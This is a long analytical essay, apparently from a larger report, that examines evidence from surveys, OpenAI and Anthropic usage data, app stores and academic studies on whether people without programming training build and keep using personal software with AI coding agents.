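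YouGov made it easier for people to say no, and 52 percent said they would not consider using AI to assist in coding. Another 11 percent had already used it that way, 25 percent had not but would consider it, and 12 percent weren't sure. If everyone who was unsure or would consider it went ahead, the total would reach 48 percent, just short of a majority.

The word "coding" in the YouGov survey probably put some people off, since a person who would never consider coding might happily tell an app builder about her grocery list. All About Cookies probably erred in the opposite direction by making the offer sound effortless. People who said no can also change their minds, and plenty of people who had no interest in chatbots in 2023 use them now.

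Neither can establish how many people act on such a wish, which would require asking the same people a year later what they had built. Many of the wishes may not be for personal software. The survey also asked about side hustles and extra income, and 96 percent of respondents wanted to earn more money that year, so some of the 59 percent probably had in mind an app to sell. And a wish to build one particular app is at most a sign that someone will try building software, not that she will do it regularly. She may make the budget tracker she has wanted for years and then never build anything else.

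## Usage records from AI companies and app stores

Usage records are counts taken from the logs AI companies keep of every request to their products. Unlike surveys, they don't depend on people to remember accurately and answer carefully when asked if they have built software. But each covers only one company's products, and that company chooses which totals to publish.

### Programming in ChatGPT

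In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's data and found that 4.2 percent of messages were about computer programming.

The share of people who program with ChatGPT could be much smaller or larger than the share of messages about programming. Suppose 100 people each send ten messages about dinner or homework, and one student sends 44 about programming. Programming then accounts for 4.2 percent of the messages but less than 1 percent of the people. The student might also be learning to code or fixing somebody else's program rather than making an app.

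OpenAI still publishes data of this kind. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026 from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage. It excludes business accounts and all activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents technical uses.

Those omissions matter more than they used to. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex generated 64 percent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for business customers in June 2026, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. When individuals move their programming to Codex, those messages also disappear from the ChatGPT data. If 42 of every 1,000 messages were about programming and half of those moved to Codex, 21 of the remaining 979 would be about programming. The share would fall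 from 4.2 to 2.1 percent even though people were programming as much as before.

The data are more useful for learning what else people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and looking for information as the leading uses. Multimedia, which includes making and analyzing pictures, reached 7.8 percent of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. That is nearly twice programming's share in the 2025 study, so the new things ordinary people make with ChatGPT may well be pictures.

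### How OpenAI identifies a non-developer

Codex is closer than ChatGPT to what the forecast describes, because it can build and run a whole program. In June 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of Codex users: people with individual accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers did not read anyone's messages.

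One classifier labeled each request as developer activity, such as writing or reviewing code; general knowledge work, such as drafting a memo or analyzing a spreadsheet; or personal use, such as hobbies, household finances and self-teaching. Each user then received the most common label among their requests over 30 days. "Non-developers" are the knowledge workers and personal users together.

The labels therefore depend on what people asked for, not on whether they can program. A nurse with no programming training who spends a month building a rota app with Codex may well count as a developer, while a professional programmer who uses it mainly to write reports counts as a non-developer. Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees and found that more than 90 percent of engineers were labelled developers and more than 90 percent of sales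 staff were labelled knowledge workers. This supports the labels for people who use Codex for their usual work, but it doesn't test them for people like the nurse, who are the subject of the forecast.

The growth in non-developers using Codex attracted the most attention. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 their number grew by a factor of 137 among individuals, 189 in outside organizations and 12 among OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says they were doing "some kind of agentic work", which may not resemble an engineer's work.

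The method may exaggerate the growth. According to the growth chart's caption, users were labelled based on their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who tried Codex for a hobby in August 2025 and had given up by the spring would have no label and might be missing from the August count, which would make the growth multiple larger. The chart also relies on a 3 percent sample of users, so it includes few non-developers from August, when hardly any used Codex.

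### Fewer than one account in a hundred

Fewer than 1 percent of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Johnston and colleagues define an active user as someone who used ChatGPT or Codex in that period, and opening Codex once counted as using it. Of those Codex users, about 38 percent were non-developers, so non-developers who used Codex made up less than 0.4 percent of active individual accounts. "Household admin", the category that best fits a sleep tracker, was the main use for 0.7 percent of individual Codex users.

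Codex was much more common at work. At outside organizations, 17.3 percent of active users had used it, up from almost none the previous August, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). But engineers did much of that work, with Codex producing 26.8 percent of the average engineer's output and 1.9 percent of the average legal worker's.

Nearly all of OpenAI's own staff used Codex, including the lawyers and recruiters. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that every number comes from the company that sells the product, and that the paper by Johnston and colleagues doesn't address whether OpenAI encouraged employees to use it. The first objection is right. Even the co-authors David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania worked on the paper as paid contractors for OpenAI. The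 second is mostly wrong, because Johnston and colleagues mention training sessions and an internal effort to spread Codex, and say that OpenAI isn't typical.

OpenAI is still an interesting case because its employees didn't face most of the usual obstacles. They had no usage limits, plenty of colleagues to ask and a good reason to learn. Engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that people in business departments did with Codex. People outside engineering can evidently take up such work when their employer makes it easy and expects it of them, though few families are in that position.

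### One million people, and seven doublings

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2 June 2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent of them, or about 1 million people, were knowledge workers, equal to 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's user base of around a billion. Personal users, at just over 5 percent of the Codex total, add about a quarter of a million. Applying the paper's higher share of 38 percent to all Codex users gives 1.9 million non-developers, still about 0.2 percent of a billion.

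Both this small share and the 137-fold growth can be correct, because the growth could have started from a small number. Growing 137-fold in the ten months from August to early June means doubling about every six weeks. If the group of a million knowledge workers had grown at that rate, it would have started with only about 7,300 people.

If the number of non-developers using Codex kept doubling every six weeks or so, ten more doublings would take it from 1 million to about a billion by August 2027. That is roughly how many people use ChatGPT now. It is hard to believe the growth will last that long, because products usually reach the most interested people first.

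If the number of doublings halved in each ten-month period, it would fall from about seven to three and a half, then to one and three quarters, and so on. All the later periods together would add only about seven more doublings, and the total would grow from one million people to 137 million and level off. That would be an enormous success for OpenAI, and equal to about a ninth of ChatGPT's current weekly users.

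Ten months of growth from such a small start is not enough to distinguish these two futures, or to rule out growth stopping earlier, at 5 or 10 million. The figures also don't measure how many of the people make software.

### What happened after June

Codex kept growing, but OpenAI changed what it counted.

| When | Weekly users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | More than 1.6 million | Codex |
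| 2 June 2026 | More than 5 million | Codex |
| 21 July 2026 | More than 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late August 2026 | About 20 million | Probably both |
| 29 September 2026 | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The March figure comes from Fortune (2026). ChatGPT Work carries out longer tasks such as research and preparing documents. It opened in July, less than two weeks before the combined total passed 10 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The September total comes from *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网).

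Someone who had ChatGPT Work prepare a slide deck in September counts toward the 35 million even if she has never opened Codex, so the table does not show a sevenfold rise in Codex use since June. 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article on another Chinese portal, criticized OpenAI in July for merging the two products without at first explaining what "active" meant. It also reports that OpenAI reset customers' usage limits at successive milestones and temporarily lifted a five-hour cap, which would have encouraged people to use the products more.

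ChatGPT itself had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The 35 million, who included professional programmers and people making slide decks, were about 3 percent of that number. The share who build software could be higher, because some people build small programs in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation or with another company's product. Still, the figure suggests that only a minority of people who already used AI every week used agents.

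Growth shows some signs of levelling off elsewhere. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites estimates by the tracking firm TickerTrends that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew by 5.2 percent and Codex by 20.8 percent in the four weeks to 10 August. At those rates, Claude Code would take over a year to double and Codex about 15 weeks. Huxiu's explanation is that Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easiest to persuade. The Codex estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcements, according to which the combined total doubled in about a month, so either ChatGPT Work supplied most of the growth or TickerTrends measures something different.

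### What non-developers make

OpenAI's June report gives a better idea of what the million knowledge workers were doing. In a given week, 72 percent of them made what OpenAI calls artifacts, such as reports, memos, contracts, images, PDFs and spreadsheets. Forty-six percent used Codex for "code implementation" and 41 percent for research. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* adds that 42 percent used it to manage applications. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one person could do several of these things in the same week.

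If the 46 percent is right, about 460,000 knowledge workers had Codex write or change code each week. That figure is an unreliable count of app makers. Johnston and colleagues explain that code implementation covers everything from a one-line tweak to a complete application, so a researcher's throwaway script for removing duplicate rows from a table would be included. Some of these knowledge workers could also program already.

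Apps are also missing from the list of fastest-growing categories. Data analysis more than doubled in a week, and most of it was labeling data. Research grew by 37 percent and artifacts by 36 percent. Nothing can double every week for long, so these rates probably reflect a new feature or a very low starting point. In a shorter announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), OpenAI says knowledge workers "primarily" make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. In a second list, of things they increasingly do, it puts "lightweight tools that previously required engineering support" last.

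Codex began as a tool for making software, so OpenAI had strong reason to feature apps if it could. Its emphasis on documents is therefore fairly good evidence that most of these customers want documents.

The report does describe some people who built what they needed. Luke Xing, who has hearing loss in his left ear, described the problem to Codex and got a desktop app that tests his hearing at different frequencies and adjusts the sound for each device. His app fits the forecast of personal software because no commercial product dealt with his problem. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor in California, has Codex write scripts that update his course pages, and he estimates that they save him four to five hours a week. OpenAI picked both examples, so they show what is possible but not what is typical. The report doesn't describe either man as a beginner, and a mathematics professor is more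 likely than most people to have programmed before.

People have also begun to ask for bigger tasks. Johnston and colleagues sampled individuals who allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and had a model estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. The largest request usually came at the start of a conversation, followed by smaller corrections. This pattern would fit a parent making a sleep tracker as well as a consultant having a long report written.

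### What people take away from Claude

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index was the first to classify what each conversation produced. It covers Anthropic's own Claude chatbot and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Explanations were the most common result, at 17 percent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

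A sixth is about four times programming's share of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, but the Claude figure counts conversations by their main result, while the ChatGPT figure counts messages by topic. Claude's audience is also unusually technical, with people in computer and mathematical jobs accounting for roughly 30 percent of its use, compared with 4 percent of American employment. The sixth includes scripts and other technical work, so finished apps must be a smaller share.

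In personal conversations, which are the most relevant to homemade apps, explanations made up 25 percent of the results and recommendations 22 percent. Many of these people presumably had a small problem that an app could fix. A father who asks Claude how much a six-month-old should sleep gets an answer within seconds, without having to maintain an app.

Claude Code produces fewer explanations than the chatbot and Cowork do, and its users leave more of the decisions to the AI. For a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. On weekends, a smaller share of Claude Code use went to backend architecture and data storage, and a larger share went to games, trading programs and the design of AI agents. This looks like people building things for themselves in their free time, though many of them are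 probably developers who also use Claude Code during the week.

Apps are also among the most demanding requests. A work conversation about building one used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Apps, websites and games also leave Claude an unusually large number of choices. Unlike a paragraph supplied for translation, which settles almost everything, a request for a sleep tracker leaves open details such as how to handle naps.

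### Sign-ups, projects and people who stay

Logs from app builders such as Replit, Lovable and Base44 should be the best evidence, since people go there to make apps, but "user" can mean several things. Suppose 1,000 people register with an app builder in January, 600 start a project, 200 come back in February and 50 are still building in June. The company can truthfully advertise 1,000 users, but only the 50 count toward the regular-use threshold.

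Figures from Lovable, a Swedish company, show how the meaning of "users" can change. In July 2025 it reported 2.3 million active users, of whom about 180,000 paid. That November its chief executive, Anton Osika, told TechCrunch that it was close to 8 million users and that people were starting 100,000 new products a day. The second total was not described as active users, so the two figures don't establish that activity more than tripled in four months. At 100,000 new products a day, at most about one user in 80 started a product on a given day. A "product" could also be a first draft that its maker never reopened.

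Retention, the share of customers who stay, can mislead too, especially when a company calculates it from revenue. If 100 customers pay $20 a month and 40 of them leave, the company has kept 60 percent of its customers. If the other 60 move to a $35 plan, its monthly revenue rises from $2,000 to $2,100, and it can report revenue retention of 105 percent.

Even an accurate count of returning customers doesn't quite test the forecast, because it measures how often people build apps, not whether they use them. A parent who makes one sleep tracker and never edits it again looks like a lost customer in the company's records, even if the parent still uses it. The same records would count someone who starts a new app every weekend as a success, even if that person uses none of them. To test the replacement threshold, a company would have to count how many homemade apps their makers still open months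 later, leaving out apps made for sale.

### Why app stores are a poor guide

App stores count new submissions independently of AI companies, so these counts could help measure the boom. Reviewers have noticed more apps. In Six Colors' *Sorry, new developers, it’s vibecodetown* (2026), the technology writer Glenn Fleishman says he gets three to five emails a day promoting new apps for Apple devices, and that a colleague gets dozens. He suspects that AI wrote most of the apps and many of the emails.

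But submission figures measure the number of apps, not the number of people making them. If 1,000 professional developers each release one app a year, and coding agents then let each release two, submissions double even though no one new is making software. Companies can also submit many near-copies of an app that sells well.

The count would include Fleishman's own app, Mister Plimsoll, which warns when a Mac's drive is filling up. He built it with Claude's help after a reader asked for such a program and he couldn't find a suitable one. He mostly reviewed the code and changed little of it, but debugging and refining the app still took him dozens of hours, and he says it would have been impossible without his decades of coding. He has programmed since he was ten but had never learned Apple's programming languages well enough to make a Mac app. An app like his shows that AI extends what an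 experienced amateur can do, but it is not evidence about people who have never programmed.

Most personal software is never submitted to an app store. Apple charges developers $99 a year and reviews each app before it goes on sale, and a parent has no reason to pay the fee and wait for a review for an app with two users. An app builder can host the sleep tracker as a web page, which both parents can open from a link. Luke Xing's hearing app can run on his own computer without anyone's approval. If a million families made apps in these ways next year, the number of app store submissions would not change.

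## Studies of whether people without training succeed

Counts of users and apps don't show whether people who try to build software get what they wanted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In these sessions, people in other occupations who used Claude Code to write code succeeded almost as often as people who work in software.

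### How Anthropic judged success

Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and judge the user's occupation and satisfaction, rather than asking users. For occupation, it used clues such as vocabulary, file names and documents like legal filings or a school curriculum. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as a sign of a programming job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing contract clauses still counts as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70 percent of sessions.

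The model also rated whether users had achieved their goals fully, partly or not at all. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as the program passing its tests, the user saying that it worked, or the user committing the code (saving it as a step in the project's history).

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, when the session changed code | 34% | 89% |
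| Other occupations, when the session changed code | 29% | 88% |
| Users rated as novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| Users rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Most sessions did not reach verified success, even among professionals. A parent's session would not count as verified if she got a working sleep tracker but left no tests, commit or thanks. Programmers commit code and run tests out of habit, which probably helps them on this measure. The partial success measure is too generous, since a tracker that fails at midnight might count. The real success rate for people outside software could be almost anywhere between 29 and 88 percent, and Anthropic can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

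The gap between occupations is small on both measures. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers scored slightly higher than it. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they are happy with the result.

### What Anthropic means by an expert

The table rates users' expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices when it breaks one. Novices reached verified success about half as often as everyone else. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge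 of the subject seems to be enough. Anthropic concludes that success depends on understanding the problem, whether or not the user has any training in coding.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's own example of an expert is someone with deep knowledge of a codebase, so in many of these sessions, knowing the subject means knowing about software. The model also rated users' expertise partly on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice, and the method would then produce part of the link between expertise and success.

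The users were also self-selected, so someone who opened Claude Code, saw a command line and closed it again contributes little or nothing to the data. People outside the software industry aren't necessarily untrained, either. Glenn Fleishman, who made the Mister Plimsoll app, would probably count as a media worker, but he has programmed since he was ten.

Anthropic also found that the share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33 percent to 19 percent in seven months, though this doesn't show how many hours people spent debugging. The share fell partly because people used Claude Code more for other things. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10 to 20 percent of sessions, and running software grew from 14 to 21 percent. If we leave those uses out, fixing still fell from about 43 percent of the remaining sessions to about 32 percent, which suggests that newer versions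 of Claude made fewer mistakes or repaired more of them without being asked. Success rates rose both for people who work in software and for those who don't, but the gap between them stayed the same.

### One hundred students in Zurich

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) report an experiment with 100 students from universities in Zurich. The students first took tests of computer science, general reasoning and writing. For the writing test, they explained a technical concept to a reader who didn't know the field. They then all completed the same three vibe-coding tasks.

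In each task, students were given a finished app to try out, such as a meal planner, and had to get an AI to reproduce it or add a feature. They had no written description to copy, so they had to work out what the app did and put it into words. One of the three apps had deliberately meaningless labels so the AI couldn't guess its purpose. The students never saw code. The AI was the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.

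One of the researchers then graded each feature on a four-step scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations", without knowing whose app it was. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average student scored 45 and the best scored 83. These scores are not success rates. Several students ran out of time when close to a correct solution.

The computer science test was the best predictor of the three, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). General reasoning had a correlation of 0.35 and writing 0.29. Some students do well on every test, so the researchers also adjusted for general reasoning. The correlation for computer science then fell to 0.28. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, a result that could be due to chance.

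These effects are modest. A student who beat about 84 percent of the others on the computer science test would be expected to score only about 7 points above average at vibe coding. Computer science and writing together accounted for 21 percent of the differences in students' vibe coding scores. The quality of students' prompts, which an expert graded separately, correlated more strongly with those scores, at 0.48. Students who used AI more frequently scored slightly lower.

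All 100 students had some training. They were required to have passed an introductory computer science course, to have used AI for programming before and to speak advanced English, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the public could build an app. Computer knowledge also varies much more among the public, so the gap between the strongest and weakest builders would probably be wider than in Zurich.

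In other ways the students had a harder job than a parent would, because they had to copy somebody else's app under a time limit. A parent knows what she wants and can take all evening. A correlation also doesn't show that a computer science course would help her. Thorgeirsson and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment that did include people with no programming experience. Participants had to explain a task to an AI. Those with programming experience did slightly better, but how people explained the task mattered more, such as whether they gave plenty of examples.

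### Beginners at hackathons

Hackathons, events at which teams build software against a deadline, have let in people with less training. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) studied a nine-hour hackathon at a Brazilian university, where 31 undergraduates worked in nine teams with tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Lovable. The researchers don't give the model versions. Of the 27 students who answered a survey afterwards, 19 said their app was mostly or completely functional, six said it was partly functional and two said it didn't work. All but three thought their app had bugs.

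Those 27 answers cover only nine apps, and the builders were judging their own work. All but four of the respondents were studying computing. Those four, from subjects such as film and design, could rely on teammates, so we can't tell what they would have managed alone.

*Code for All* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a month-long online hackathon that barred participants from editing code by hand. The most popular models were ChatGPT 5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the second half of 2025. One participant who had never programmed used ChatGPT 5.0 to make a working mood journal that keeps earlier entries, then followed ChatGPT's instructions to put it on the web. Three judges gave it an average of 77 points out of 100, before a bonus for meeting early deadlines. The journal closely resembled a mindfulness app that the organizers had demonstrated in a workshop.

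That beginner finished, but most teams did not. The organizers registered 184 teams and received 40 valid projects. The success rate was 22 percent if the other 144 teams all tried and failed, but it might have been close to 100 percent if they all lost interest before starting. Chen and colleagues don't report which happened, and their average score of 81 covers only the finished projects.

### A teacher, a calculator and 24 hours of testing

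Studies of people making tools for their own jobs are closer to what the forecast describes. *TaskArtisan* (2026) asked six professionals, including a middle-school teacher with no coding experience, to make a small tool for a problem at work. They used Artifacts, a feature of the chatbot Claude that runs the programs Claude writes. Participants could type in a question or paste in writing and get back the information or feedback they wanted.

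*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly small tool, hardly more complicated than a sleep tracker. Eye doctors who give regular injections need to know how many weeks have passed since the last one, and counting on a calendar is slow. The app calculates the number of weeks from two dates, which saves about 30 seconds per patient. It took less than 15 minutes to make with a browser-based app builder (the model isn't named).

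This review was written by enthusiasts who chose their own examples and varied in programming skill. Someone also checked the calculator's code by reading it, which an untrained doctor could not have done. Ong and colleagues call knowing the basics of coding perhaps the most essential requirement for getting the benefits. They say their own study of clinicians with little or no coding experience showed early promise, with important caveats.

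*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes the most recent and most detailed case. In September 2026, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest, who is one of the paper's two authors, built an app for managing school trips. She had no background in software development, but she knew Microsoft's database program Access well as a user and had just completed an online course in Google's AI tools. She wrote a long description of the app in Romanian, with rules such as class sizes of 10 to 27 students. Google AI Studio produced the app in about seven minutes and included plausible Romanian schools and pupils as sample data. The paper doesn't specify which Google model was used.

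The two authors spent more than 24 hours testing the app. It rejected impossible birth dates picked from a calendar but accepted them when typed in. It let the authors schedule a trip for the year 1. In the list of trip totals, the headings were shifted one column to the left, so every number appeared under the wrong label. The app also wasn't the Access program she had asked for.

This case doesn't prove that almost anybody can vibe code, though Mancas and Mancas consider it proof, because it involved one keen teacher whose co-author was a database specialist. He had made her earlier apps, and he added four technical requirements to her description to prevent serious bugs. He also made a comparison version in Access in about four hours. The case is better evidence that a good first draft now takes minutes and that checking it can take days. A teacher working alone would not have spent 24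 hours on this, because much of that time went into examining the app for a paper. She would have spotted the shifted headings immediately, but she might not have noticed the birth-date problem until someone mistyped a year.

### What non-coders say about their own building

In February 2026, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 people who already vibe coded, with equal numbers of non-coders, novices and professionals (*From Prompting to Verification*, 2026). ChatGPT was the most popular tool in every group. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the typical non-coder gave a 5 to the statement "Vibe coding lets me build software I could not have built otherwise", while the typical professional gave it a 3.

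The groups all thought the code was often flawed. Non-coders tended to agree that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the AI's code, while professionals tended to disagree. About 45 percent of professionals always checked the code before using it, and the only people who admitted to never checking were non-coders. Fawzy and colleagues therefore call vibe coding "partially democratising", meaning that more people can make software but the ability to judge it hasn't spread as far.

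The difference may shrink with practice. Once the researchers accounted for how long people had been vibe coding and how much they coded without AI, being a non-coder no longer predicted how they dealt with bugs. But the study had only 162 people, so it could easily have missed a remaining difference.

Some of the non-coders may also have known some coding. Fewer than half said they never coded without AI. The researchers asked about experience twice, four weeks apart, and 25 of the 96 people whose answers they could match gave a different answer the second time.

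The survey doesn't provide a success rate, because people who had tried vibe coding and given up were unlikely to be in it. Online accounts don't provide a reliable one either, because people probably write more readily about an app that worked the first time than about one that took a frustrating weekend. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forums and similar sources, classed 64 percent of 132 reported experiences as instant success and 11 percent as breakdown or abandonment. But when Fawzy and colleagues asked whether everything often "just works", the typical answer in all three groups was neutral.

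### Where beginners get stuck

In 2004, Amy Ko, Brad Myers and Htet Htet Aung described six barriers that beginners ran into while learning Microsoft's Visual Basic .NET. They made the list for people writing code, but it helps explain which difficulties AI has removed.

| Barrier | What the beginner doesn't know | With AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What exactly the program should do | Lower |
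| Selection | Which feature of the language to use | Nearly gone |
| Use | How to use that feature | Nearly gone |
| Coordination | How to make the parts work together | Much lower within one app |
| Understanding | Why the program did something unexpected | Lower, until the AI gets stuck |
| Information | How to look inside the program and find out | Lower, until the AI gets stuck |

A parent writing a sleep tracker in 2004 would have had to work out which command subtracts one time from another (selection), what to type after it (use) and how to make a button update the total (coordination). An AI now does all of this without mentioning it. Some coordination problems now arise between AI tools instead. Students at the Brazilian hackathon had trouble connecting the tools when they passed work from one to another.

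AI lowers the design barrier by producing a draft for the parent to react to, but it can't supply facts that only she knows. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite research by Lucchetti and others (2025), which found that the success of beginning programmers' prompts depended mostly on whether they contained the necessary information. Technical vocabulary made little difference. Beginners whose prompts failed often reworded them without adding information, which rarely helped. Newer models are better at generating questions about missing information, so this may already happen less.

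Understanding and information are the hardest barriers to assess, because users don't encounter them until the AI fails. If the parent reports that last night's total is wrong, she never needs to know why as long as the agent fixes it, but after three failed attempts she has little idea what to try next. That would fit the novices who abandoned Claude Code sessions and the non-coders who gave up on code they couldn't follow. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make people more productive but leave them understanding less. It acknowledges that productivity may be enough for a personal project done for fun, and a sleep tracker is a good example of one.

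### Tests with newer models

Several of these results are already old. Claude Sonnet 4 came out about seven months before the point when Andrej Karpathy says coding agents began to work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is also old. It concluded that people outside the profession would probably struggle to build anything complex by vibe coding alone. The school-trips app suggests that this was still partly true in September 2026, though by then the difficulty was in testing the app rather than getting one.

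In the study *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), some participants described tasks to GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-5, in sessions that began in August 2025. The researchers later gave the same tasks to Claude Code, which finished sooner than the participants using Copilot had. They suspect that participants with a coding agent would have completed more of the tasks. But the later test had no participants, and the researchers wrote the task descriptions themselves. It therefore shows that the tools improved, but not how well beginners can describe tasks to them.

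*AppLooper* (2026) comes closer to a field trial with ordinary adults. It was open to anyone aged 18 or over, whatever their programming background, and each participant built apps from their own ideas using two AI systems, both running on the model Agnes 2.5-flash. However, ten of the participants were students or professionals in computing, and the aim was to compare the two systems using participants' own ratings of quality, effort and trust. A trial of the access threshold would need to recruit people who hadn't volunteered to build anything and count everyone who gave up.

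### Why the sessions and the experiment disagree

Anthropic found that a coding background hardly mattered, with a gap of 5 percentage points between occupations. The Zurich study found that knowledge of computer science was the best predictor of success, but the effect was only about 7 points out of 100 for a student well above average. The two scales aren't comparable, but the findings disagree less than they seem to, and neither suggests that people without a computing background are bound to fail.

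Who took part probably explains some of the remaining difference. Suppose 10 accountants in every 100 are good with computers and would succeed in 30 percent of their sessions, while the other 90 would succeed in 10 percent. If only those 10 use Claude Code, Anthropic's data will show accountants succeeding 30 percent of the time, about as often as programmers, even though the rate for all 100 would be 12 percent. The Zurich researchers paid everyone a flat fee and gave them all the same tasks, so their study was more likely to include people who would never have tried vibe coding on their own.

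The tasks also differed. Claude Code users chose their own projects, so an accountant could work on accounts and avoid anything too difficult for her. The Zurich students had to copy set apps that none of them had special knowledge of. Claude Code can also run a program and correct its own errors, while the students had to find the faults themselves.

Because all of this changed at once, the published results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the people studied and how much from better AI. Thorgeirsson and colleagues designed their tasks and scoring so that others could reuse them. If people who had never taken a computing course did the same tasks with a current agent and scored about as well as students who had, the newer tools would be the more likely explanation for the disagreement. If they did much worse, much of the small gap Anthropic found would probably be due to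 who chooses to use Claude Code.

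## Whether people want to build software

People who open Claude Code have already decided to make something. Skeptics think that most people never will, however easy it becomes. Their argument has three premises:

1. People want a result, such as less paperwork, and not a tool that produces it.
2. Ready-made software is cheap and good.
3. Specifying an app and checking it are work, even if an AI writes the code.

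They conclude that making apps easier to build will not turn most people into builders. David Peterson drew the same lesson from Airtable.

### Wanting the hole dug

*A bespoke software revolution?*, by Jason Fried, whose company 37signals sells the project-management software Basecamp, argues that most people tolerate computers. Fried imagines a three-person accounting firm overwhelmed by paperwork. The accountants want the paperwork gone, and maintaining their own system would be "another job on top of the job". He adds that owning an excavator doesn't make a homeowner a contractor, because "most people just want the hole dug". He expects a few outliers to build serious systems, but says they are almost always people who were already dabbling in software.

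Fried's other examples are a law firm and a logistics company with 40 trucks. His argument is stronger for systems a business depends on than for personal software, because a bad route planner would cost the logistics company money every day, while a bad sleep tracker would do a parent little harm.

He is surely right that most people want results, but wanting a result can lead people to build. The woman with the choir learned HTML just to get a web page. If describing an app became the easiest way to get rid of paperwork, the accountants would have a reason to describe one.

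Katie Parrott, who had no coding background, was building a workflow tool with AI one weekend when she read a post on X. It claimed that consumers had no desire to make apps and that vibe coding appealed only to people who already wanted to code the old way. About a thousand people had liked the post. Parrott wrote in Every's *It's Me, Hi. I'm the Vibe Coder* (2025) that as far as they were concerned, "I didn't exist". She describes people like herself as writers, designers and business owners with a specific problem they understand well.

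One such person disproves the post but not Fried's claim, because he allows for exceptions. Parrott was also making the tool for Every, which publishes articles about AI, so she had more encouragement than most people. She doesn't expect everyone to become an engineer.

Justine Moore of a16z agrees with Fried about who builds software now, but she blames the products rather than a lack of desire to build. She writes that vibe coding has attracted developers, founders, designers and product managers who know what a terminal is, "maybe 1% of the population". That figure was a guess, and the surveys suggest that more people than that have built something. Moore has no engineering background, and only about half of the projects she starts succeed, after she has pasted in many error messages. She thinks people want an outcome but today's tools offer them a capability, and that a simpler product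 would lead to "millions of people building software who never thought they could". Her firm would gain if she were right, since it has invested in Wabi, one of the two products she praises.

### Good software that closes or changes

The writer Joan Westenberg argues in *AI twitter's favourite lie* that people want a commercial budgeting app such as Mint or YNAB to do the job and don't want to create their own. Westenberg says they pay monthly fees for all kinds of software to avoid building or even configuring it. WordPress has made websites easy to build for over twenty years, Westenberg adds, yet most small-business owners still pay someone else to do it or pick a template and never touch it again.

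These subscriptions are weaker evidence than they look, because for most kinds of software the alternative was to write code or hire someone who could. Someone who subscribed to avoid that might make her own app if she could describe it in ten minutes. Budgeting is one of Westenberg's better examples, though, because anyone with a spreadsheet has been able to make a simple budget for forty years, and many people still pay for YNAB.

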